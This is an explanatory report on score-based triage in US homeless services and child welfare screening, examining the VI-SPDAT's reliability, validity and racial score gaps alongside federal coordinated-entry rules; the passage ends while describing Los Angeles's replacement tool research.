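# Algorithmic Triage in Homelessness and Child Welfare Services and What It Shows About Human Oversight

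## Why agencies score people for housing and families for investigation

Algorithmic triage in social services means using a score, calculated from a questionnaire or government records, to help decide which cases an agency takes up first. In the United States, homeless services use scores to rank people for subsidised housing, and child welfare agencies use them to help choose which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In both, a worker normally decides whether to follow the score or override it.

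Each service has more cases than it can handle. The annual count by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) recorded about 771,000 homeless people on a single night in January 2024. The most sought-after help is permanent supportive housing, which combines services with a subsidy that has no time limit. Federal rules reserve it for people with disabilities and their families. Vacancies are rare because residents may stay indefinitely and little new funding is available. In 2024, 88% of the funds in the main federal homelessness programme went to renewing existing grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HUD's FY2026 Continuum of Care Program Competition* (2026).

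Child abuse hotlines also have a queue. When a teacher, police officer, relative or neighbour calls, a screener has to recommend, often within minutes, whether someone should investigate. The screener has the caller's account and the agency's files on the family, which may be empty or hold hundreds of entries across several databases. Investigators' time is limited, and so is the screener's capacity to read it all. Erin Dalton, who directs human services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, argues for scoring on this ground in StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, an article from around the end of 2025: "The gut isn't just that good at this".

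### Coordinated entry and its federal rules

Without a shared system, a homeless person has to apply to each shelter and housing provider separately, and each provider picks its own tenants. Coordinated entry replaces this with one local process that assesses people and refers them to housing. HUD requires it as a condition of funding from its Continuum of Care programme. Roughly 400 local planning bodies, also called Continuums of Care, apply for the grants.

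*Responsibilities of the Continuum of Care* (2017), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each Continuum of Care to run "either a centralized or coordinated assessment system" that gives people an initial, comprehensive assessment of their needs. HUD's definition of such a system includes "a comprehensive and standardized assessment tool", according to rule text circulated by NCCEH, a North Carolina homelessness coalition. HUD began to use the term "coordinated entry" in 2015, and a 2017 notice added a requirement for standardised prioritisation, according to *Coordinated Entry Resources* by the software vendor Bitfocus. The rules require a standardised tool but let each community choose which one, which does much to explain why a short questionnaire with a numerical result spread so quickly.

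Austin, Texas, follows the usual sequence. Under Austin ECHO's *Coordinated Entry Written Standards* (2021), a household completes a survey called the Austin Prioritization Index. The answers suggest a type of housing and place the household in a community-wide queue, from which housing programmes fill their vacancies. Some programmes offer permanent supportive housing. Others offer rapid rehousing, which provides up to 24 months of rent help and regular meetings with a case manager. When the subsidy ends, the tenant may stay in the same home. Providers that serve victims of domestic violence may run a separate process if it meets HUD's requirements.

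Federal support for coordinated entry has weakened since 2025, although communities are still legally required to have it. In the 2024 funding competition, a community could earn 6 of 200 basic points for an effective coordinated entry system and work on fair housing. The National Alliance to End Homelessness' *Side-By-Side Comparison of CoC Scoring FY2024/25 vs. FY2025* (2025) shows that HUD's November 2025 funding notice dropped this item. The next notice, HUD's *FY 2026 Continuum of Care Competition and Youth Homelessness Demonstration Program Grants* (2026), again gives no points for it in the main review, but repeats the requirement that grantees use their local system. HUD judges new coordinated entry projects on four one-point criteria, one of which is a standardised assessment. A project needs only three points, so it could pass without meeting that criterion, though the underlying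 regulation would still bind the community.

The notices' larger effect is on the housing available to people who reach the front of the queue. Until 2024, communities could place about 90% of the money needed to renew their existing projects in a protected first tier. The 2025 notice cut that share to 30%. Congress then set a floor of 60%, which is the share the 2026 notice uses. The 2026 notice also reserves $1.3 billion of about $4 billion for new projects, with priority for transitional housing, which lasts at most 24 months, and for services that come without housing. HUD had funded no new transitional housing since 2012. The National Alliance to End Homelessness' *FY2026 Continuum of Care Competition NOFO Information* (2026) estimates that at least 97,000 people would probably lose permanent housing as a result. The Alliance is an advocacy group and a plaintiff against HUD.

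The earlier policy, Housing First, offers housing without requiring treatment. In its *Continuum of Care FAQ*, HUD blames the policy for "indefinite subsidies" and for barring programmes from requiring residents to take part in services. The department wants a wider range of services and an emphasis on self-sufficiency and recovery.

The courts have so far sided mostly with HUD's opponents. A federal court vacated the 2025 notice, and Congress told HUD to renew that year's grants without a competition. Another ruling vacated the 2026 notice on August 7, 2026, but an appeals court stayed that ruling on September 16, which let HUD proceed during the appeal. On November 20 a federal judge in Rhode Island again ruled that HUD could not go ahead with the changes, according to the National Homelessness Law Center's *Court strikes down Trump administration's homelessness policies for the fourth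 time* (2026). The Law Center represented plaintiffs in the case, but Shea's *RI federal judge says HUD overstepped authority in latest homelessness funding changes* (2026) reported the ruling independently. For people waiting on a coordinated entry list, the outcome matters as much as the choice of questionnaire, because the same score can lead to a permanent home, a temporary one or no offer, depending on which local programmes have funding.

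### From a hotline call to a removal

In child welfare, a referral is a report to the hotline that a child may be abused or neglected. State law and policy define what counts, and the details vary by state. Kentucky's procedure, described in the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* (October 2026), gives a fair idea of the steps.

Intake staff check whether the report meets the state's basic criteria: the child's age, whether the agency can locate the child, whether the alleged abuser is a caretaker, and the kind of maltreatment the caller describes. Some reports drop out automatically at this point, and others go to a response that is not an investigation. For the rest, the worker completes a checklist of allegations, which produces a recommendation. After any consultation, staff make the final decision to screen the referral in,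 which sends it on, or screen it out, which closes it without an investigation. Further questions determine how fast someone must respond.

An investigator then visits the home, talks to the child and the parents, and decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. The agency may close the case, offer services such as counselling or drug treatment, or ask a court to approve the child's removal into foster care. In an emergency, removal can come before the court hearing.

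The federal Children's Bureau estimated that hotlines took about 4.4 million referrals involving 7.8 million children in fiscal year 2023, and that agencies screened in slightly under half of those referrals. Agencies found roughly 546,000 children to be victims of maltreatment that year, and about 175,000 children entered foster care. Alex Adams, who heads the federal Administration for Children and Families, told StateScoop that the national data run about two years behind.

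Most of the sorting therefore happens at screening, when agencies have the least information. Screening also matters particularly for poor families. A United Nations report cited by StateScoop found that neglect allegations accounted for more than 75% of child removals in the United States, and that many of these allegations arose from conditions of poverty, such as unstable housing. The Kentucky legislature's staff list complaints that their state's screening fails to distinguish neglect from poverty and that the agency does not link repeated reports about the same child. A score built on past records may help with the second problem, but it could worsen the first if poverty itself leads to more records.

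### Three kinds of tool

Agencies use the word "tool" for instruments that work quite differently. A points questionnaire asks a person a fixed set of questions and adds up points for the answers. One example is the VI-SPDAT, a short self-report survey that became the best-known instrument in homeless services. Anyone can recalculate the score by hand from the completed form, but the score depends on what the person is willing to tell a stranger.

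An expert-built checklist puts questions to the worker instead. Kentucky's screening instrument belongs to a family called Structured Decision Making. Specialists and officials write down the criteria that ought to matter, such as an injury to a very young child, and a rule leads from the ticked items to a recommendation. The worker still has to judge whether each item applies. (Some checklists used later in a case weight their items by statistics from past cases, so the border with the next kind is not sharp.)

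A predictive risk model uses administrative records, such as earlier referrals, jail bookings or use of public mental health services, instead of an interview. A computer searches thousands of past cases for patterns that preceded some recorded event, then estimates the chance of that event in a new case. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which shows call screeners in Allegheny County a score from 1 to 20, is the model researchers have studied most. Its developers choose which event the model predicts, and neither the worker nor the family can calculate the score by hand.

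The prevalence of each kind of tool is known only roughly. The federal rules require practically all of the 400 or so Continuums of Care to have a standardised assessment, and most have relied on a points questionnaire, either the VI-SPDAT or a local replacement. Child abuse hotlines commonly use checklists, but predictive risk models remain the exception. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) summarises a 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, which found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it. About four years later, StateScoop counted only "a handful" of state and local agencies. The counts may differ partly because the survey covered any predictive analytics in a state, while StateScoop counted agencies with a risk model. Saxena and Guha also report that Los Angeles County and Oregon had shut their programmes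 down, while StateScoop lists both as current users, though agencies do sometimes drop one model and later adopt another.

The main dates are these:

- 1990s: child welfare agencies begin to adopt formal risk assessment.
- Late 2000s: Common Ground, a New York housing charity, turns medical research on deaths among homeless people into the first Vulnerability Index, a survey for street outreach.
- 2012: HUD's rule makes coordinated assessment a duty.
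- 2013: the consultancy OrgCode and its partners merge the Vulnerability Index with a longer assessment to make the VI-SPDAT.
- August 2016: Allegheny County starts using the AFST at its hotline.
- 2017: HUD requires standardised prioritisation.
- By early 2021: OrgCode has announced that it will phase out the VI-SPDAT.
- June 2022: Oregon stops using its child welfare model.
- Around the end of 2025: federal officials meet with 21 state and local child welfare agencies to promote predictive models, and Idaho prepares a statewide one.
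- November 2026: a federal judge blocks HUD's second attempt to redirect homelessness funding.

The federal government was therefore encouraging prediction in child welfare in the same months in which it stopped rewarding communities for coordinated entry.

### What a mistake costs, and to whom

A high score in homeless services brings a person closer to an offer of help. At a child abuse hotline, it makes an investigation more likely, which can end in a child's removal from the family. Some homeless people with high scores never receive an offer, and some investigated families receive services they wanted. Still, the difference affects how people behave towards the tool. Someone seeking housing has a reason to disclose illness and addiction, while a parent has a strong reason to hide them from the agency. A model that uses administrative records can score parents without their disclosing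 anything.

Reliability is how consistently a tool scores the same person across occasions, assessors and items. Validity is how well the score measures or predicts what the agency uses it for. A false positive is a case the tool flags although the feared event would not have happened, and a false negative is a case it does not flag although the event does happen.

Suppose that a hotline receives 100 referrals, each for one child in a different family, and that 10 of the children will suffer serious harm if nobody steps in. The tool flags 20 families, including those of 6 of the 10 children, so it produces 14 false positives and 4 false negatives. It has sorted 82 families correctly, but flagging nobody would have been correct for 90. If a second worker enters the same 100 families and the tool flags 20 again, but only 11 are the same as before, it has a reliability problem. A tool could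 also be perfectly reliable and still not valid. One that only counted previous calls to the hotline would give the same answer every time, but it might mainly measure how often neighbours call.

If the agency lowers the threshold, it might flag 40 families and catch 9 of the 10 children in danger. It would then miss one child instead of 4, but needlessly investigate 31 families instead of 14. No calculation can settle whether that is an improvement, because it depends on how one weighs leaving a child in danger against investigating a family needlessly.

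Now suppose the 100 cases are homeless people, 10 of whom will die or become gravely ill without housing, and there are 20 vacant homes. The score again picks out 6 of the 10. The other 14 people who receive homes needed them too, so the harm falls on the 4 who stay outside. Lowering the threshold does not help them, because there are still only 20 homes. A false positive at the hotline harms the family the tool flagged, while one in the housing queue harms someone further down the list, who will probably never learn of it.

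Real agencies cannot know these numbers so exactly. When a screener closes a referral, harm to the child may go unnoticed, and when a person gets a home, nobody can observe what would have happened had they stayed homeless. The errors that are hardest to count differ between the two services, which makes it harder to judge whether a worker was right to override a score.

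## How the VI-SPDAT scores a person and whether the score can be trusted

The VI-SPDAT turns an interview of about seven minutes into a number between 0 and 17. Version 2.0 for single adults, in OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), has 27 numbered questions, or 34 with the sub-questions. Nearly all of them call for "yes", "no" or a one-word answer. Families and young people have their own versions. The interviewer adds up the points in five parts:

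| Part | Points available | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Before the survey | 1 | Being 60 or older |
| History of housing and homelessness | 2 | Sleeping outdoors; a year or more of continuous homelessness, or four episodes in three years |
| Risks | 4 | Four or more contacts with emergency services, police or jail in six months; violence or self-harm; legal trouble; exploitation or risky behaviour |
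| Socialisation and daily functioning | 4 | Debts or no income; no enjoyable planned activities; trouble with washing, eating or other basic needs; homelessness that followed a broken relationship |
| Wellness | 6 | Physical health; substance use; mental health; a bonus point for having all three; problems with medication; homelessness that followed abuse or trauma |

For a total score of 0 to 3, the tool recommends no housing intervention. A score of 4 to 7 leads to an assessment for rapid rehousing, and 8 or more to an assessment for permanent supportive housing. On paper, even a high score leads only to a further assessment.

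Every point has the same weight, and most points cover several questions joined by "or". One "yes" to any of the six questions on physical health earns the point, and further yeses add nothing. A pregnant woman with heart disease and a disability gets one point for her health, the same as a man gets for having a bookie who thinks he owes money. People may refuse any question, but refusing a yes/no question earns no points.

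### Either side of 8

A hypothetical 52-year-old man has slept in a park for 14 months. He tells a volunteer that he has an unpaid fine, owes money to a former landlord, has a chronic lung condition and would struggle to keep a home because of his drinking. He answers no to every mental health question. The VI-SPDAT gives him one point each for sleeping outdoors, the length of his homelessness, the fine, the debt, his lung condition and his drinking. His total of 6 puts him in the band for rapid rehousing.

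On Thursday an outreach worker he has known for months repeats the interview. He gives the same answers, but adds that depression once cost him a flat. This gives him the mental health point and the bonus point for having all three kinds of problem. His score is now 8, which puts him in the band for permanent supportive housing, although nothing in his life has changed since Monday.

Small accidents can have the same effect. Suppose two women in neighbouring tents each have 7 points and went to an emergency room three times in the past six months. Three contacts add no points. If a police officer then tells one woman to move along while the other is out, the first woman has a fourth contact and her score rises to 8.

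### How a triage tool came to stand alone

*Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns to Homelessness* (Petry, Hill and colleagues, 2021) traces the questionnaire to two earlier tools. The first, Common Ground's Vulnerability Index, recorded signs that a person might die early, such as repeated hospital stays, liver or kidney disease, HIV and past frostbite. Community Solutions, a non-profit that grew out of Common Ground, used it in a national campaign to house 100,000 people between 2010 and 2014. The second, OrgCode's SPDAT, is a longer assessment of how well someone is likely to cope in housing, and it requires a trained assessor. The VI-SPDAT score therefore combines two different things, how much danger a person is in now and how much support they would need to stay housed.

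Community Solutions and OrgCode's *VI-SPDAT Manual* (2014), written for version 1, presents the short form as a first screen. It compares the short form to the triage desk of a hospital emergency department and the full SPDAT to the doctor who then sees the patient. The manual recommends using both, but it allows a community to start with the short form alone and refer people straight to housing based on the score, while warning that this is "less precise".

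For someone on the borderline between two kinds of housing, they advise doing the full SPDAT and tell communities not to leave the choice to the case manager, because that would undermine consistency. They give the same advice when a worker knows something the person has not disclosed. Communities that had only the short form could not follow this advice.

Many communities used only the short form. Both tools were free, but the full SPDAT required paid training, while the short form needed no special training. By mid-2014, 13 suppliers of the databases that homeless services use had built the short form into their products. HUD also cited it by name in its guidance and, according to Petry and colleagues, cited no other tool that way. More than a quarter of Continuums of Care reported using it in 2015, and Petry and colleagues think the real share was higher. It remained the most widely used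 tool of its kind until shortly before the *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023), which came out of a project to improve triage in Los Angeles.

Charlotte, North Carolina, is one of the places that used the short form as its main measure of need (Salim, 2021, *Examining the Reliability and Validity of the Second Version of the Vulnerability Index*). When critics attacked the tool in 2019, OrgCode's president, Iain De Jong, replied that it was "not an assessment" but a triage tool. This matched the tool's design, but the 2014 manual had allowed communities to use it as an assessment.

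A panel of experts that HUD convened in November 2014 found that the assessment tools then in use, including the VI-SPDAT, were "evidence informed" but had a limited evidence base (HUD, *Assessment Tools for Allocating Homelessness Assistance*, 2015). Hundreds of communities had adopted the VI-SPDAT before its scores were independently tested for consistency.

### Whether the same person gets the same score

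Brown and colleagues (2018) published the first peer-reviewed test of the VI-SPDAT, *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)*. They used the records of 1,495 people whom staff in one Midwestern county had assessed with version 1 between 2014 and 2016. To check consistency, they looked at people who had answered the questionnaire twice within two weeks, one month or three months. They report in *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (Homeless Hub, 2018) that 89% of those who took it twice got a different score the second time.

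The 89% figure counts a change of one point the same as a change of six, and it does not show how many people crossed from one band to another. Version 1 included four items that the interviewer scored by observation. These were especially inconsistent, and Version 2 dropped them. Salim, summarising the study later, applies the 89% only to those four items, but in the study it refers to the scores in general.

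Salim tested version 2 on 204 chronically homeless adults in Charlotte, who had an average score of 9.76. Too few of them had answered it twice for him to check whether assessors agreed, so he measured internal consistency, meaning how far the items go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a questionnaire with k items:

α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

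Alpha is 0 if the items are unrelated and approaches 1 if people who score on one item tend to score on the others. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7. The whole questionnaire (0.795) and its risks section (0.732) met that threshold, but the sections on wellness (0.650), daily functioning (0.284) and housing history (−0.232) did not.

The negative figure reflects the form's design rather than a blunder. The form gives the same point for either long, unbroken homelessness or several recent episodes, and the two answers tend to move in opposite directions. Someone who has been homeless without a break for five years has had few separate episodes, while someone with four recent episodes has had homes in between. More generally, the items in a list of separate dangers need not correlate as the items of a depression scale should. Being over 60 and having debts are both reasons for concern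 even if they rarely occur together. The low figures do more to undermine the idea that the total measures a single quantity called vulnerability. Salim tested that idea with factor analysis, which checks whether answers fit a presumed structure. Neither a single overall factor nor a version with subgroups fitted the answers adequately.

Even a respectable reliability of 0.795 leaves a wide margin of error. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of one minus the reliability. In Salim's sample that is 3.39 × √(1 − 0.795), or about 1.5 points. The usual 95% range is twice that in either direction, so a person who scores 8 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 5 to 11. Someone with a true score of 7 would score 8 or more over a third of the time.

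Errors of this size would also change the score on roughly four retests in five, which makes the 89% in the Midwest less surprising. The calculation understates the tool's error because alpha does not account for differences between interviewers or between days.

The largest body of evidence on those differences comes from Utah. *Chronically Inaccurate?* (Rehn, 2026) analysed 57,767 records from 2014 to 2022, covering the short and long forms for both single adults and families. A 2025 paper on reliability used the same state data, with a sample that included 7,169 people who answered the VI-SPDAT and 4,526 who went through the full SPDAT. The National Low Income Housing Coalition summarises that paper in *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025).

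The full SPDAT had good internal consistency, but the VI-SPDAT's was poor overall. That is a worse result than Salim's, perhaps because he studied only chronically homeless people in one city. For every version, two assessments by the same worker agreed more closely than two by different workers. The Utah researchers suggest that people speak more openly to someone they know. A worker who remembers the last interview may also steer the next one towards the same answers, which would make the score more consistent without making it more accurate.

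Agreement also fell with time, most sharply when between six months and a year had passed. Some of the drop must reflect real change, since people fall ill, lose their belongings or leave hospital. Whatever the cause, a score may be badly out of date by the time a home becomes available, because many communities reassess people once a year.

### What a higher score predicts

The strongest evidence in the tool's favour is a study by Petry and colleagues. They followed 11,036 adults in 16 communities who had been living outdoors or in places such as vehicles when staff assessed them with the VI-SPDAT, and who had since left homelessness. Of these adults, 29.7% were back in the local homeless services system within a year. Each extra point on the VI-SPDAT was associated with 19% higher odds of returning, after adjustment for age, race, gender, sexual orientation and year.

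The detail around the cut-off is more revealing than the average:

| Score | People | Share who went to permanent supportive housing | Returned within a year, all destinations | Returned from permanent supportive housing | Returned from rapid rehousing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,225 | 2% | 14.7% | 24.1% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 1,505 | 43% | 34.7% | 15.8% | 48.8% |
| 9 | 1,705 | 75% | 33.0% | 22.5% | 65.3% |
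| 10 | 2,022 | 95% | 29.0% | 26.7% | 90.9% |

Only 29 people who scored 7 entered permanent supportive housing, compared with 644 who scored 8. A quarter of the whole sample scored 7 or 8, so a one-point error could have changed the outcome for many people.

Two findings support the tool. Among people in permanent supportive housing, who all received broadly the same help, the share who returned rose from 15.8% at a score of 8 to 35.4% at 13 and more than half at 14 and above, though it did not rise at every step. Among people who scored 8 or more, 56.2% of those placed in rapid rehousing returned, compared with 28.9% of those placed in permanent supportive housing. This fits the tool's recommendation for that score range, although staff chose the placements and the groups may have differed in other ways.

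Third, and harder to explain, the overall return rate jumps at a score of 8 instead of climbing steadily. It is between 12% and 18% for scores of 5, 6 and 7, 34.7% at 8, and between 26% and 36% for scores of 9 to 13. The jump also appears among people who found private housing on their own without a subsidy, whose rate went from 15.4% at 7 to 51.4% at 8. People's needs should not jump at the exact score where an administrative rule changes. Perhaps people with 8 points had more reason to return to the system because they still had a claim to a permanent home, or perhaps staff handled or recorded their cases differently. Either way, the rule itself may cause part of the difference in returns that the score appears to predict. The data also came from OrgCode, which owned the tool, and the score and other factors together explained little of the variation in who returned.

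Brown and colleagues found a weaker link. Higher scores were associated with more returns over two years, but the association was not statistically significant. The type of housing a person received did predict return. The researchers concluded that recommendations based on the score "are likely arbitrary". The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a weak association can easily reach significance among 11,036 people in 16 communities and fail to reach it in a smaller group in one county.

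### Why return is an ambiguous test

Suppose 100 people have high scores and 100 have low ones. Without help, 60 of the high scorers and 20 of the low scorers would return to a shelter within a year. The community gives all the high scorers permanent supportive housing, which cuts their returns to 20. The records show 20 returns in each group. The score appears to predict nothing, even though it correctly identified who was at greater risk, because the housing removed the difference in returns.

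The effect of housing is probably large enough for this to matter. In Utah, Rehn found that people without a housing voucher returned to a shelter after a median of 28 days, compared with 841 days for people in rapid rehousing and 1,522 for those in permanent supportive housing. These people were not randomly assigned either, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the groups rather than the effect of housing.

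If high scorers return to services more often even after moving into supportive housing, the score may have identified the people with the greatest difficulties, or the housing may not have suited them. Returns are also an imperfect measure of homelessness. Petry and colleagues could count a return only if the person came back to services in the same local area, so someone who moved to another county, or who slept in a car and never asked for help again, counted as a success.

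Comparing people who score just above and just below the cut-off would come closest to showing how people fare with and without an offer of supportive housing, since someone who scores 7 differs little from someone who scores 8. But the comparison would only work if interviewers recorded answers faithfully near the cut-off, and Brown and colleagues suspected that some workers misreported scores to get their clients housed.

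The evidence on health avoids this problem, because a researcher can measure health at about the time of the interview. Salim compared scores with established questionnaires that 64 people had completed within four weeks of the VI-SPDAT. The total score correlated moderately with symptoms of post-traumatic stress (0.42) and psychiatric symptoms (0.34), but hardly at all with physical health (0.05). Among another 56 people, who had completed the questionnaires between 8 and 52 weeks apart, the score accounted for 8% to 9% of the variation in two measures of mental health and 1% in physical health. The samples are small, and since everyone in them was chronically homeless, the narrow range of circumstances will have weakened any correlation. Still, a tool developed from a list of medical risk factors ought to correlate more strongly with physical health.

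The larger studies did not test whether the VI-SPDAT predicts death, which the Vulnerability Index was originally designed to do. Petry and colleagues set aside the 868 people in their data who had died, treating death as a separate question. Brown and colleagues, Salim and Rehn looked at other outcomes. So the claim that a high score identifies the people most likely to die on the street rests on the VI-SPDAT's origins in the Vulnerability Index, not on tests of the VI-SPDAT itself.

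Fackler and Cronley (2025), in *The Reliability and Validity of the VI-Spdat*, systematically reviewed the literature and found only nine studies that met their criteria. They concluded that the tool lacked stability, reliability and validity, and noted that white people scored higher in several of the studies. They also reported that scores were weakly linked to health and that housing type was the better predictor. This closely matches Salim and Brown and colleagues, so the review probably adds little independent evidence. It does confirm that few people had checked a tool used in more than 1,000 communities.

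### What people will tell a stranger

A person gets points for drug use, sex work, past abuse and "mental health or brain issues" only by disclosing them, sometimes to a volunteer they have just met. The interviewer asks for a name, date of birth and Social Security number before the scored questions, and asks to take a photograph at the end. In the 2014 sample script, interviewers stress honesty and warn anyone tempted to shade the truth that "you are just being dishonest with yourself".

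King's 2018 dissertation on Travis County, Texas, which Salim summarises, is the one comparison of people's answers with their medical records. It found that people often failed to report medical conditions that were in their records and rarely reported ones that were not, even though a high score can lead to a home. Some may not have known their diagnoses, and others may have been ashamed or afraid of what an agency would do with the information. According to the *Workbook* (2020) for version 3, the developers amended the wellness questions partly because they worried about how accurately people report health conditions.

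Some questions also require insight that illness can take away. To get the mental health point, a person must say that they have lost housing because of their mental health or that it would make living alone hard. Someone with severe paranoia may say no and believe it. Version 1 let the interviewer score a point for signs of severe mental illness. Version 2 removed items that relied on the interviewer's observations. This allowed the same survey to be done by phone and eliminated some of the least consistent answers, but interviewers could no longer record even obvious signs of illness.

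Interviewers affect the result in other ways. Brown and colleagues suggest that poor training may have contributed to the inconsistency they found, along with people's wish to give acceptable answers. Service providers elsewhere have told researchers that trust, the wording of questions and the comfort of both parties affect the score. Studies cited in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) report that, in data work generally, frontline workers record information less accurately and consistently when they face conflicting values. A worker who rounds up an answer for a desperate client is making a kind of override that nobody can see or review.

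Since May 2017, Charlotte has instead let caseworkers openly challenge a score they believe misses someone's real condition by sending the case, with evidence, to a three-person review committee. Caseworkers who make referrals cannot sit on the committee. Typical grounds for a challenge include severe mental illness, serious medical conditions and frequent use of ambulances or emergency rooms, all of which the questionnaire is supposed to detect.

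### Whether a rough measure beats a queue

The tool's defenders reasonably argue that a rough measure of need is better than none. When each provider picked its own tenants, help often went to whoever arrived first, and staff could pass over people who seemed difficult. OrgCode and Community Solutions complained that some communities were relying on gut instinct and "making it up as they go along." With a common questionnaire, every agency asks the same questions.

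Part of that benefit does not come from the score. A single list across all agencies would spare people from rushing from one agency to another even if the community ranked them by date of arrival or drew lots. The questionnaire is justified only if it picks out needier people than those methods would, and none of these studies made that comparison. The authors say that housing outcomes are better with a tool than without one, but their claim concerns the full SPDAT "when used properly", not the seven-minute version.

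The indirect evidence suggests that the score is better than chance at identifying people in psychological distress and people who will struggle to stay housed, but not clearly better than a queue at identifying people who are physically ill. A queue roughly favors people who have been homeless longer, but the form gives only one point for length of homelessness.

How accurate a score needs to be depends on the decision. The VI-SPDAT can probably separate someone with many severe problems from someone with hardly any, because a ten-point gap between two people is far larger than the error in either score. But most decisions are between people with closer scores. Two in five people in Petry and colleagues' sample scored 7, 8 or 9. In a city with 20 vacant homes and several hundred people at 8 or above, the score bands do little to decide who gets a home. If staff use the score to rank people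 within the top band, they will be choosing between people next to each other on the list whose scores differ by less than the margin of error.

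## Racial and gender gaps in housing scores and the tools built to replace the VI-SPDAT

In most places where researchers have compared VI-SPDAT scores by race, white adults score higher on average than Black adults, although the tool gives no points for race. The gap is modest among adults and much wider among young people. Random error evens out over thousands of interviews, but a gap between groups does not. Whether the gap is a fault in the tool depends on whether people with lower scores are actually in less danger.

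### Who scores higher, and by how much

The consultancy C4 Innovations collected assessments made between 2014 and 2018 in and around Portland, Seattle, Tacoma and Roanoke, Virginia. In *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*, Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019) pooled the results for 18,793 single adults in three of these areas, leaving out Tacoma's county because it used its own variant of the form. White adults averaged 9.16 points and everyone else 8.71. Among white adults, 63.4% scored 8 or more, the range for permanent supportive housing, compared with 57.9% of the others. These racial gaps are not adjusted for people's actual risk.

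Combining everyone who is not white into one group hides differences among them. Black adults averaged 8.39, about three-quarters of a point below white adults. American Indian and Alaska Native adults averaged 10.83, the highest of any group. Among 6,065 families, 55.5% of white families and 53.0% of all other families scored 8 or more, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The study is often cited for the claim that people of colour were 32% less likely to get a high score, a figure that Petry and colleagues repeat. The figure comes from misreading an odds ratio of 0.76, which means that the odds for people of colour were 24% lower. The researchers instead divided 1 by 0.76, which shows that the odds for white people were 32% higher. Odds ratios also exaggerate differences in likelihood when the outcome is common. In the study, 57.9% of people of colour and 63.4% of white people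 got a high score, so people of colour were about 9% less likely to get one.

Los Angeles has a gap of similar size in a much larger set of records. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023) covers 139,931 assessments of single adults and young people from 2016 to 2022, obtained through a public records request. Los Angeles has so few homes that it counts only scores of 12 or more as high priority. By that measure, 32% of white adults scored high, compared with 28% of Latino adults and 26% of Black adults. The gap shrank only slightly after the reporters adjusted for sex, age over 60, veteran status, year and part of the county.

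Young people answer a different version of the form, and the racial gap in their scores is far wider. In 2021, 67% of white young people scored high, compared with 56% of Latino young people and 46% of Black young people, according to The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing*.

Women tend to score higher than men, but mostly if they are white. In the C4 data, women had 46% higher odds than men of scoring 8 or more, after adjustment for age, race and ethnicity. Cronley, a social work researcher at the University of Tennessee, expected Black women to score highest in a large community sample, because women without shelter face a high risk of trauma and Black people are more likely to become homeless. Instead, white women scored above Black women and above all men, even though Black and white women were similarly likely to say that trauma or abuse had made them homeless.

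Petry and colleagues, however, found that Black adults were as likely to return to homeless services as white adults with similar answers and the same kind of housing. If the form understated Black adults' difficulties, one would expect them to return more often. Native American adults had 70% higher odds of returning, but the study included only 117 of them. Women had 17% lower odds of returning than men.

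### How a gap arises when race earns no points

Many of the form's points depend on contact with services. For example, someone who has never seen a doctor cannot get the point for not taking prescribed medication. Wilkey and colleagues point out that the question assumes access to medical care and gives no points for untreated illness.

The items with the widest gaps concern health and addiction. In Los Angeles, 35% of white adults and 24% of Black adults earned the point for substance use. The gap was 8 percentage points for physical health and 7 each for mental health and use of emergency services. Among young people, 45% of white and 30% of Black respondents earned the mental health point. In the C4 data, white adults were more likely to earn the point on eight of the 16 items. People of colour were more likely to earn it on three: sleeping outdoors, lacking enjoyable activities and struggling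 with basic needs.

These differences could reflect actual health, access to diagnosis, or willingness to talk. Willingness to talk can matter a lot. Chantel Jones, a Black woman in Los Angeles, told The Markup that her first score was too low for housing and that her case manager could not explain why. A couple of years later she retook the survey with a case manager she trusted and said more about her drinking and mental health. Her score rose, and about a year later she moved into a studio apartment.

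Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black adults take the survey, and that 40 in each group have depression severe enough to threaten their housing. If 30 of the 40 white adults mention it but only 20 of the 40 Black adults do, the survey will show a gap of 10 people where none exists. Some of the people who don't mention it will score two points lower as a result, as the man in the park did.

Wilkey and colleagues also make a weaker argument. They found that earning a given point was associated with a larger rise in the odds of a high score for white adults than for people of colour, and they treat this as a sign of bias in the items. But a point adds one to anyone's total, so the difference must come from the other points people earned. The finding describes the same gap again without explaining it.

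A gap in average scores also does not prove that the tool is wrong. Black people made up 40% of homeless people in the United States in 2018 but 23% of people in poverty. If discrimination makes some Black people homeless who would otherwise have kept their homes, Black homeless adults might on average be less ill than white homeless adults, and an accurate health questionnaire would give them lower scores. To tell whether a gap comes from an error in the tool or a real difference in health, researchers need to know what happened to people after the interview.

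### Los Angeles tests the questions against harm

In 2018 a Los Angeles committee on Black people experiencing homelessness asked for research on the city's scoring tools. The resulting project ran from 2020 to 2023, and *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR, 2023) is its final report. The researchers worked with an advisory board, and 73% of its members had been homeless.

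They began by choosing what the score should predict. Vulnerability does not appear in any database, so they needed a proxy target, meaning a recorded event that stands in for the thing of interest. They considered death alone, but the records captured only some deaths, and those were disproportionately of white people. With the community's advice they settled on a broad measure, which counted a person as harmed if any of these appeared in county records within two years of the interview:

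- an emergency or inpatient visit to a county health facility
- a stay in a county mental health crisis unit
- a booking by the sheriff, or probation
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder at a county facility
- death, as recorded by the medical examiner

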